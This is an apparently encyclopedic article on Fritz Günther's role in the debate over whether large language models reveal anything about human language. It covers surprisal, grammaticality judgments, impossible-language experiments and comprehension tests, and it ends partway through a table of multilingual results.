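# Fritz Günther and the debate over whether language models model human language

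## What the two sides claim about language models and human language

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict words in very large amounts of text. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and they write fluent, mostly grammatical prose. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they also reveal anything about human language. Some researchers treat the models as evidence of how people learn and know a language, and a few call them the best theory of human language so far. Others think the models work so differently from people that their success reveals little about human language.

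Fritz Günther, a psychologist at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin who builds computational models of word meaning, has co-written several of the experiments that sceptics cite. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Günther and Evelina Leivada compared the grammar judgments of three language models with those of people, and concluded that adopting the models as theories of human language "is not motivated at their current stage of development". His university profile page, *Dr. Fritz Günther*, lists a psychology degree from Tübingen with a minor in mathematics, research posts in Tübingen and Milan, and, from December 2021, a research group in Berlin on why speakers choose particular names for things. He has been a visiting professor of psychological methods at Humboldt since October 2025.

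### Probability, surprisal and grammar

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word piece) that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives its string probability. The numbers become tiny very quickly, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

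Here $w_i$ is the word and $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the words before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has three. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

Grammatical sentences do not always have lower surprisal than ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" has a probability of about $2^{-49}$, a surprisal of 49 bits, while the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" has a probability of about $2^{-55}$, or 55 bits. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

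The usual remedy is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one targeted feature. For example, the experimenter compares the probability of "are" with that of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Using the same preceding words removes most other influences. Futrell and Mahowald report that on such pairs GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of singular ones, where human accuracy is 85%.

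Grammaticality, or whether a sentence obeys the rules of a language, also differs from acceptability, or how good the sentence sounds to a speaker. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most people stumble over it. Generative linguists, the school that Noam Chomsky founded, explain the mismatch by separating linguistic competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge with limited memory and attention.

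### Piantadosi's argument and Katzir's reply

In 1957 Chomsky contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. Presumably neither string had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would reject both as equally remote from the language, while every speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. Generative linguistics grew out of arguments like this one. Its best-known claim is that children have an innate universal grammar, because the evidence they hear would otherwise be too thin to learn from (the "poverty of the stimulus"). Modern models do separate such strings, though not by much. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) gives GPT-2's probability for "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" as about $2^{-90}$, and for its reversal about $2^{-93}$, eight times lower.

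In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi took the most radical position, proposing that language models are serious theories of human linguistic cognition and better than any that generative linguistics has produced. Generative linguists had doubted that a learner could get syntax from statistical relations between unanalysed words. Piantadosi argued that language models do this without starting with a grammar, and he concluded that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails.

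The best evidence for the learning half of this argument comes from experiments that control what a model is trained on. In one that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which the subject and verb were always next to each other. That text fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The two rules require different verbs after "The key to the cabinets". The models had never seen such a sentence, but they favoured "is", as people do.

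When several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a learner prefers. This preference is called inductive bias. Linguists long assumed that a successful learner must have hard limits on the grammars it can consider. Futrell and Mahowald point out that very large networks, flexible enough to memorise all their training data, often generalise better than restricted ones, apparently because training gives them a soft preference for simple solutions. On this view, an innate universal grammar is still a viable hypothesis, but it is no longer the only way to explain how learning succeeds.

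Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, answered Piantadosi within months in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023). His test is whether a model trained on as much data as a person receives ends up with the same knowledge. His main example is a rule about gaps. English allows "the singer that Ann met and that Bob will write about", where both halves of the coordinated clause leave a gap for the singer. It does not allow "the singer that Ann met and that Bob will write a song", where only the first half does. When Katzir asked ChatGPT which sentence was better in a longer pair of this kind, it chose the wrong one. Four other models that he and two colleagues had tested in 2022 also failed on this rule. Katzir also compares languages. No known language has a quantifier "gleeb" such that "Gleeb boys smoke" means that boys outnumber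 smokers, though the idea is easy to express with a verb. Linguists explain such absences by innate biases, and Katzir sees nothing in a language model that would produce them.

Parts of Katzir's reply are out of date. He showed that GPT-3.5 could not recover from a misreading when told to think longer, and concluded that models have no distinction between competence and performance. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering now often improve with more time. He also claimed that models cannot distinguish how likely a sentence is from whether it is grammatical, which the minimal-pair results at least complicate. But he anticipated better models, and said that a larger one trained on more text would change nothing, because his comparison is with what a child learns from a child's input.

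His opponents accept the facts on that point. Piantadosi wrote that the training sets exceed a child's input "by a factor of at least a few thousand", a passage that Müller (2025) quotes against him in *Large Language Models*. Futrell and Mahowald also accept the gap but see no evidence that built-in grammar would close it. Networks with built-in syntactic trees learn somewhat more efficiently but still need far more text than a child, and formal linguistics has no rival system that learns a language in practice. The gap is a serious problem for the claim that the models explain how children learn, but a much smaller one for the narrower claim that syntax can be learned from text at all.

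Müller, a linguist at Günther's university, thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong kind of object. He argues that even a perfect replica of a brain would be a feat of engineering rather than a theory of language, because it would not explain why some structures are grammatical and others are not. He also thinks other evidence refuted Chomsky's claims about innateness decades ago. So one can reject Piantadosi's conclusion without accepting universal grammar.

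Kyle Mahowald's position is more moderate than Piantadosi's. In 2024 he and his colleagues distinguished formal competence, command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. They credited the models with much of formal competence but not with functional competence. He and Richard Futrell now argue that models are useful to linguistics in the way that image-recognition networks have been to the study of vision. Engineers built those networks for practical purposes, and their layers turned out to resemble stages of processing in the primate brain. In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and that the best description of human linguistic competence is still in the linguistics literature. They reject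 the inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words.

### Possible and impossible languages

The sceptics' most ambitious argument is that models can learn impossible languages, rule systems that, according to some linguists, no human could acquire as a natural language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) traces the idea of such languages to universal grammar, because anyone who knew its principles could design languages that violate them. The standard examples are rules that count words, such as one that puts the negation in the third position after the verb.

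Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If the three are right, a model's success with English explains nothing about English, because the same model would do as well with a language no child could learn. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues make the same argument in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) and call the models "useless for linguistics".

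Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, noted in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) that hardly anyone had tested the claim. They rewrote every sentence of a modest English corpus according to various rules and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times per version. Some rules shuffled or reversed the words, and one, WordHop, moved the verb's ending four words to the right. They measured perplexity, which rises with a model's average surprisal on new sentences, so a low value means the model has learned the language well.

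English, or a control version very close to it, always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles had the highest, and the counting rule made very little difference. The researchers therefore measured the surprisal of the displaced verb ending and found it lowest when the ending was right beside the verb. GPT-2 also learned to expect the ending four words later, but less well. Kallini and colleagues suspect a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together.

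Part of this result was unavoidable, because randomly shuffled text is inherently less predictable and any learner would have a higher perplexity on it. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, similarly object that the impossible languages models find hard are more complex, or random. Reversal is a fairer test, because it destroys no information and a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions.

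Tim Hunter, a linguist at UCLA, found a different problem, in the counting rule. Linguists do not claim that people find counting harder than adjacency. They claim that dependencies between distant words follow constituency, the grouping of words into nested phrases, and never a count. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English moves the third word to the front. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" it moves the eighth. No count picks out both, but "the auxiliary of the main clause" does. As Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out, WordHop's control puts the ending directly after the verb:

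| Version | Where the ending goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | directly after the verb | He clean **s** the bookshelf with glee |
| WordHop | four words after the verb | He clean the bookshelf with glee **s** |
| Hunter's proposed comparison | after the verb's object | He clean the bookshelf **s** with glee |

The experiment compared the top two rows, so it may show only that GPT-2 handles nearby elements more easily than distant ones. The comparison relevant to Chomsky's claim is between the bottom two rows.

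Results from other languages are mixed. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but not always. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, a paper that Günther co-wrote, point to the exception in Italian, where an impossible variant had lower perplexity than Italian itself. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports 54 comparisons across nine languages. The real language did better in 28 of them, about what chance would give. Real word order was easier than word order shuffled within small windows in eight of the nine languages, as a locality bias would predict. But fully reversed text was easier than the real language in seven, including English, which contradicts the earlier result.

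The claim of Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull is too strong if taken without qualification, because GPT-2 does learn some scrambled languages less well for reasons other than their randomness. The opposite claim, that GPT-2 has a general preference for languages humans can learn, does not hold beyond English. None of these experiments compared rules based on counting with rules based on constituency at equal distance, and all of them used the same small, old model.

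Futrell and Mahowald now say that a model need not fail on impossible languages to be informative, and that it is not clear that people fail on them either. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Hunter argues that adults in such experiments may solve a small artificial puzzle with mental faculties other than language. If so, success on a single rule proves little either way, and only the difference between counting and constituency matters.

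### Marcus's complaint and Günther's place in the dispute

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, has a separate complaint about compositional meaning, the way a sentence's meaning depends on its words and how they combine. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words but describe different events. A system that works by association may get such sentences right most of the time, but not reliably. Most recently, in *A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2026), Leivada, Marcus and two colleagues, including Günther, argue that models lack grounding in experience of the world and fall back on fixed associations between words. They asked people and models to decode sentences in which digits replaced letters. People excelled and the models struggled, and they conclude that making the models bigger will not be enough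 to solve the problem.

This argument does not require a universal grammar. Müller, who rejects universal grammar, could accept all of it, and a proof that syntax can be learned from text would not refute it. If anything, it is close to Mahowald's distinction between formal and functional competence.

The separation is less clear in a 2025 paper by Elliot Murphy, Leivada, Dentella, Günther and Marcus, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, which measures a model against linguistic theory. Gary Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), cites it among works that judge models by their fit to generative linguistics, a standard he calls "self-serving and unscientific". Futrell and Mahowald object to the questions Murphy and his colleagues used. One prompt defined "glart" as both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, then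 asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald were not sure of the answer, and when they tried the prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended one. They acknowledge that they picked an unusually fanciful item. One correct answer also doesn't establish that the model is reliable, though it does show that this particular failure was not permanent.

Günther published with Marcus and Murphy in 2024, 2025 and 2026, including a study of how well models comprehend sentences. These papers are a small part of his output. Most of his work listed by Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin concerns how people understand and invent words, and much of it uses language models as a tool, for instance to predict how readers will interpret a compound they have never seen. In a 2023 preprint, he, Giovanni Cassani and others even found that the word representations inside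 BERT, an early language model from Google, meet two requirements for "psychologically valid semantic representations".

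## Whether language models know which sentences are grammatical

Linguists learn what speakers know about their language largely by asking them which sentences are acceptable. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) put the same kind of question to language models in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, the study that brought Günther into this dispute. They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences, and the models did badly. Critics replied that asking the models was the wrong method, and most of the argument since then has been about how to measure models' grammatical knowledge.

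### The 2023 judgment experiment

The sentences covered eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Some were familiar, such as subject-verb agreement or adjective order. Others are hard for people too, especially center embedding, which nests clauses inside one another. One item, slightly shortened, is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later". It is ungrammatical because "the athlete" has no verb, and adding "won" after "hired" fixes it.

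Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to judge each sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers in total. The models were two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Eighty native English speakers, ten for each phenomenon, judged the same sentences with the same number of repetitions.

The three models gave correct answers 59%, 56% and 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They answered yes 74.7% of the time, although only half the sentences were grammatical, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical half. People did not differ significantly from the models on the grammatical sentences but were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

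A yes-response bias, the tendency to answer yes whatever the right answer is, can produce most of this pattern. Suppose someone answers yes to nine in ten grammatical sentences and to eight in ten ungrammatical ones. That person scores 90% on the first group, 20% on the second and 55% overall. The 90% looks impressive, but the only sign of grammatical knowledge is the gap of ten points between the two yes-rates. Because exactly half the test sentences were grammatical, the same gap follows by arithmetic from the published figures for each model:

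| Model | Yes-answers | Accuracy | Yes to grammatical sentences | Yes to ungrammatical sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% | 18 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% | 14 points |

The gaps are small but not zero, so the paper's conclusion that the models "are not sensitive to the violations" is slightly too strong.

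The models also answered inconsistently. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence contradicted its majority answer. Counting only the majority answers did not help, because the share of yes-answers then rose to 85%. Unlike the models, people became more accurate and more consistent as the sentences were repeated.

The models judged ungrammatical sentences better than chance only when the phenomenon tested was agreement. They were at chance on grammatical sentences with center embedding, despite their bias towards answering yes. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models can handle rules they can approximate from which words occur together, but fail when a rule depends on sentence structure.

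They also anticipated the objection that the models might not understand the question. They argued that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nothing could refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, made that objection anyway, but they also offered a different test. A grammaticality judgment is a metalinguistic task, which requires knowing what "grammatically correct" means as well as knowing the grammar. They therefore turned each of the 80 sentences into a minimal pair and compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 models assigned to the two versions. The grammatical version had the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for center embedding,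 where people were right only 47.1% of the time.

The same two models were close to chance when asked which sentences were grammatical and close to perfect when measured. Gary Lupyan, one of the co-authors, later added in *Large language models have learned to use language* that children also use language well before they can make such judgments. He reports that base models, which have been trained only to predict text, seem unable to judge grammaticality explicitly, but that they can do so after further training on even a small set of instructions and answers that contains no grammaticality judgments. Such training can hardly teach a model English grammar and more plausibly teaches it to answer questions.

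Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had answered by pressing one of two keys, while the models could give any reply. When the researchers gave the models the exact prompt that people had seen, with C for correct and N for not correct, the yes-response bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Its successor, text-davinci-003, still performed near chance, so the original wording explains its bias but not its errors. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people.

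Other work also suggests that a bias towards answering yes depends heavily on the test. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, asked 16 models from four families yes-no questions about everyday knowledge. They measured bias as the number of yes-answers minus the number of no-answers, divided by the number of questions. (On this scale text-davinci-003 would score +0.78 in the 2023 experiment.) Without instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards yes on one set of questions, and three leaned towards no on the other. Subtracting a model's average lean removed the bias and usually made the answers slightly more accurate. None of the questions concerned grammar, but a bias that reverses between sets of questions is weak evidence about what a model knows.

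"Better than the people" here means closer to the labels that Dentella and colleagues had assigned, and those labels are debatable. The experiment counted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but people accepted them in 43% of their judgments. Some participants also accepted every sentence that used "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers would. So a model that agrees with linguists more often than ordinary speakers do is not obviously more human-like.

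In *Reply to Hu et al*, published in the same issue of the journal, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the re-evaluation applied different standards to people and models. People judge sentences one at a time and need no second version for comparison. If surprisal reflected grammaticality, most grammatical sentences should fall below some cut-off and most ungrammatical ones above it. In the critics' data, the best possible cut-off sorted 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about as many as the models had got right when asked. For 13 other models, the best cut-offs sorted between 55% and 61% correctly. Cut-offs fail in cases like the previous section's example of the snails and crustaceans, where GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical string a lower surprisal than the grammatical sentence. Any cut-off that rejects the string also rejects the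 sentence.

The three also questioned the success of the newer models. The critics had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C. Treating such replies as errors puts people ahead of the two GPT-3 models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still do better than both GPT-3 models. A more serious worry is that the 80 sentences were already online, so the newer models may have trained on them.

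Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked models including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 to rate sentences from two constructions that linguists use as evidence of hierarchical structure. One was the fronting of the auxiliary in questions. The other was the parasitic gap, as in "Which report did you file without reading?", where "reading" can lack an object only because "file" lacks one too. The models reliably separated the grammatical versions from the ungrammatical. This suggests that, at least for these two constructions, models can handle rules that don't reduce to relations between neighbouring words.

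Models released since then still misjudge some sentences. For *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark in many languages, professional linguists wrote sentences involving phenomena that English lacks and selected them to be hard for current frontier models. Because of this selection, the benchmark is useful for finding errors but cannot show how often a model misjudges ordinary sentences.

In a 2026 conference talk, Günther and four co-authors asked for comparisons between people and models that match the materials, the kind of response and the testing conditions. The test with C and N comes closest to this standard, since people and models saw the same sentences, question and two options. It is also the test in which GPT-4 did better than people. The comparison of probabilities does not meet the standard, because nobody can measure string probabilities in a human brain.

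### Cold water and cold laptops

In a further experiment, Leivada and colleagues, Günther among them, tested whether minimal pairs reveal anything specific about grammar. They started from ordinary sentences containing phrases like "cold water" and changed them in four ways, with 50 items for each. The first version used a rarer but sensible noun, the second broke the word order ("water cold"), the third was grammatical but pragmatically odd ("cold tears" as something to drink), and the fourth was semantically odd ("cold laptops"). They reasoned that if surprisal tracked grammar, the ungrammatical version should stand out.

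The rarer noun made no significant difference to surprisal in any of the eight models, while the other three changes raised it in all of them. "Cold laptops" raised it more than the grammatical error, "water cold", in every model. "Cold tears" raised it about as much as the error in seven models and more in the eighth.

The paper compares this with diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder from a questionnaire on life satisfaction. If one of two people is known to have the disorder, it is usually the one with the lower score. But a low score alone is not enough for a diagnosis, because people are dissatisfied for many reasons. Similarly, a minimal pair links high surprisal to a grammatical error only because the experimenter has excluded every other reason for surprise.

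The October 2026 revision is more cautious than the 2025 original. Its title now says that probabilities "cannot reliably" distinguish possible from impossible language, instead of "cannot". The revision also notes that the experiment tested only one type of grammatical error. The word order in that error is normal in Spanish, which was probably in the models' training data.

The researchers also ask both sides to reconsider. They find that models distinguish well-formed from ill-formed sentences fairly well, so they think Chomsky and his co-authors' claim that models cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible needs qualifying. They add that linguists still have no solid theory of which grammars are impossible for people. But they do not accept that high surprisal shows knowledge of a rule, since the pattern may just have been absent from the model's training data.

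The best answer to the benchmark comes from a theory of what string probability measures. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, a paper published in its final form in 2026, treat every sentence as an attempt to express a message. Sometimes the attempt contains an error. The probability of a string $s$ is then a sum over the messages $m$ that could lie behind it:

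$$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the speaker expresses the message grammatically and 0 if there is an error. Errors are rare, so nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence comes from its own message, and its surprisal is roughly $-\log_2 P(m)$. An ungrammatical version of the same message has roughly that surprisal plus a cost $c$ for the error:

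$$S(s_{\text{ungrammatical}}) - S(s_{\text{grammatical}}) \approx c$$

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences cancels out the probability of the message only if both sentences express the same message. Otherwise, a model can reasonably give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability because its message is more likely. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower surprisal to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

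In the cold-drinks example, a reader who meets "water cold" can tell that the writer meant "cold water". The message is unchanged, so the extra surprisal measures how rare the error is. "Cold laptops" is grammatical but expresses a different message, one that hardly anyone would want to express, and its extra surprisal measures how much rarer that message is. To use invented numbers, if writers make such a word-order error once in a thousand times, "water cold" adds about 10 bits of surprisal. If they mention drinking cold laptops 16,000 times less often than drinking cold water, "cold laptops" adds about 14. Nothing limits how improbable a message can be, so a grammatical sentence that makes no sense can easily be more surprising than an ungrammatical one that does.

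| Version | Grammatical | Same message as "cold water" | What the extra surprisal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water cold" | no | yes | the error |
| "cold tears" | yes | no | a rarer message |
| "cold laptops" | yes | no | a much rarer message |

On this account, a model that had learned English grammar perfectly would produce the same result, as long as it also had realistic estimates of what people write about. The benchmark therefore shows that we can't tell from surprisal alone why a sentence is surprising, but not that the models lack grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues themselves call it uncontroversial that string probability differs from grammaticality.

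The theory also predicts that the cut-off will fail, because unpaired sentences express different messages, and those differences affect a sentence's score more than a grammatical error does. The researchers tested this with GPT-2 and a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, by measuring how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 50% means no separation. The result never exceeded 75%, even after they corrected for sentence length and word frequency. When they compared the sentences in their original pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score about 80% of the time. The theory predicts poor separation even for a model that knows the grammar, so the cut-off test cannot show whether a model knows it.

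A second prediction was that errors that lower a sentence's probability more should also lower people's ratings more. This held in both English and Chinese. The theory also implies that this link should weaken as the two sentences in a pair differ more in meaning, which held in English but not clearly in Chinese.

The sceptics still have a point, because string probability puts grammatical errors and other kinds of oddity on a single scale. Most people can tell that "cold laptops" is a strange thing to drink, that "water cold" is bad English, and that these are different faults. Success on minimal pairs shows that the models penalise grammatical errors, but not that they distinguish those errors from other kinds of oddity. If they do, the distinction has to be somewhere other than in the final probability.

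### Grammaticality inside the models

A language model represents the text at each point in a sentence as a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the sentence is grammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 50,000 English sentences and on damaged copies of them, with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. When tested on sentences that linguists had labelled, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than string probability did. It did worse than string probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility, as a measure of grammar should. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that Katzir may be wrong to deny that models separate grammaticality from likelihood.

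The probe also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, against 66% for string probability. In Russian the figures were 65% and 47%. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, string probability did slightly better.

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (July 2026), Li and Kim checked more thoroughly what such a probe detects, using an even simpler method on 25 models. They averaged a model's internal numbers over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if it lies on the grammatical side. They fitted this direction to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 sets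 of sentences, each about a particular construction. A probe succeeded on a set if it beat one fitted to scrambled labels by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, which has a thousand times as many.

Li and Kim then tried to make the probe fail. They fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Accuracy was about one point lower on average when the test sentences were implausible rather than plausible. Probes for grammaticality responded to other properties, such as plausibility or truth, in 11.2% of cases, compared with 55.9% when the test concerned another point of grammar. The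 signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical and not at the word before. A model that merely detected unfamiliar patterns of any kind would be unlikely to produce all of these results.

This is the strongest evidence so far that language models represent grammaticality as something distinct from probability, but the signal is often weak. Even in the five models where it was clearest, the probes classified only about two thirds of English sentences correctly, not far above the best surprisal cut-offs. Li and Kim deliberately used a crude probe, and a more powerful one would probably do better. The researchers also supply the labels that define the direction. A probe can show that a model's internal numbers contain information about grammaticality without showing that the model uses it. Li and Kim have not yet connected their direction to how models represent sentence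 structure.

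## Whether language models understand what sentences mean

"Understanding" a sentence can mean at least three things. A model may answer questions about the sentence correctly. It may also make mistakes where people do, which would suggest that it reads in a similar way. Or its words may connect to the things they name, as "dog" does for anyone who has met one. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting another. For example, a pocket calculator gets sums right but makes none of the mistakes people make. Günther and his co-authors have mostly measured correct answers, but they have often drawn conclusions about human-like processing and about the link between words and the world.

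### Who kissed whom

Critics of the 2023 grammar experiment had objected that judging sentences is a metalinguistic task. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) therefore tested chatbots on answering questions, which they do routinely. The researchers wrote 40 short texts about three or five named people, using common verbs and no pronouns or negation, and followed each text with a yes-no question.

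One text begins "Jessica and Mary were kissed by Alice" and continues "Jessica was kissed by Samuel and Andrew was kissed by Mary". The question is whether Mary was kissed. The answer is yes, because Alice kissed her. A reader who relied on which words are close together might wrongly conclude that Mary only did the kissing, because "kissed by Mary" comes just before the question.

Half the questions have the answer no, and these are less clear-cut. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, but the text doesn't rule out that somebody kissed her.

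Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers asked seven models each question six times, three times allowing an answer of any length and three times asking for one word. They also tested 400 native English speakers, who each answered half the questions three times. The abstract gives a total of 26,680 data points, but the human and model answers described in the method add up to 25,680.

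As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 answered correctly 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. People answered correctly about 90% of the time. To show that even GPT-4 fell short, Dentella and colleagues compared it with the best people, 51 of whom made no mistakes, but the other 349 people also fell short of that standard.

The researchers called a model's three answers to a question stable if they were all the same. Falcon's answers were stable for 83% of the questions and Bard's for 66%. Three coin flips would match 25% of the time. People hardly ever changed their answers. Gemini was among the more stable models, but it often gave the same wrong answer all three times.

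Some of the errors were strange. When asked whether Franck was read to in "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini replied at length that nobody could know without more information, such as what John was reading. Every human participant answered in one word, even when free to write more.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models lack a "compositional operator", an operation that builds the meaning of a sentence from its words and grammar. The experiment measured only answers, so it can't show whether such an operation exists. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the spread of scores. All seven models are neural networks trained to predict text, so if that design prevented them from composing meanings, GPT-4's score of 83% would need another explanation.

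### People who could not reread

In a preprint, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, argued that the experiment had overestimated people and underestimated models. They gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw text and question together, as in the original. The other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The same four researchers published the final version as Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, with results for the newer GPT-5. All the figures are for one-word answers, which is why Falcon's is higher than before:

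| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who could not reread | 73% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| People who could reread | 85% |
| o1-mini | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues also found that 40% of the questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually return. If Molly kissed Donna, it is natural to suppose that Donna kissed her back. People in both new groups and in the original data made more errors on these questions, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. There is little direct evidence on whether models err as people do, and this finding counts against the claim by Dentella and colleagues that the models' errors are "distinctly non-human". But it covers only one source of error, and Gemini's request for John's reading material has no obvious human counterpart.

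Dentella and colleagues opened their paper with ten example sentences that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly misjudged. Goldberg and colleagues asked people to rate the grammaticality of seven of them on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.85 for "More people have been to Russia than I have", which linguists class as ungrammatical, and 2.08 for "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which they class as grammatical. People, too, disagreed with the linguists' labels on most of the sentences they rated, six of the seven.

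The scoring of the longer answers was another problem. For example, Falcon correctly replied "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly in this context", but the original coding counted this as wrong. Rakshit and colleagues had new participants check all 840 long answers and changed a score only if at least 80% of the checkers disagreed with it. They found 191 answers wrongly marked as errors and 54 wrongly marked as correct. Correcting both would raise the models' average on long answers by about 16 percentage points. But the checkers did not reach 80% agreement on more than a third of the answers, so this part of the experiment may not have a precise score.

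Finally, they measured the probabilities that Llama 2 assigned to "yes" and "no" after each text. The expected answer had the higher probability for all 40 questions, although the model had scored only 66% when asked to answer them. Hu and her colleagues had found a similar gap between models' answers and the probabilities they assigned in tests of grammar.

Leivada and colleagues, including Günther, replied that a ban on rereading puts only the human participants at a disadvantage. People forget the exact wording of a sentence almost at once, while a model has the whole text available when it answers. They're right that this is unfair. A test of who can work out the answer from a text should give both sides the text, and under that condition people did better than every model from the 2024 experiment. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the 73% figure because people normally read without going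 back. It may be the better measure of everyday reading, but it doesn't make the comparison with models fairer.

The reply does not work for o1-mini and GPT-5, which outscored even the people who could reread. GPT-5 came out nine months after the 2024 article and may have been trained on the questions. This is less likely for o1-mini, which came out two months before the article. So the claim that language models cannot answer such questions in English no longer holds. Leivada and colleagues' narrower point, that a high score does not show that a model has human-like linguistic knowledge, still stands. If anything, a perfect score is slightly unlike human performance, since people who could reread still got about one question in seven wrong.

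### The same questions in twelve languages

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, a study that Günther co-wrote, had native-speaking linguists translate the 40 texts into 11 other languages. They tested 40 people per language and three models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, always asking for one-word answers. The table gives their statistical estimates of accuracy for half of the languages:

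| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
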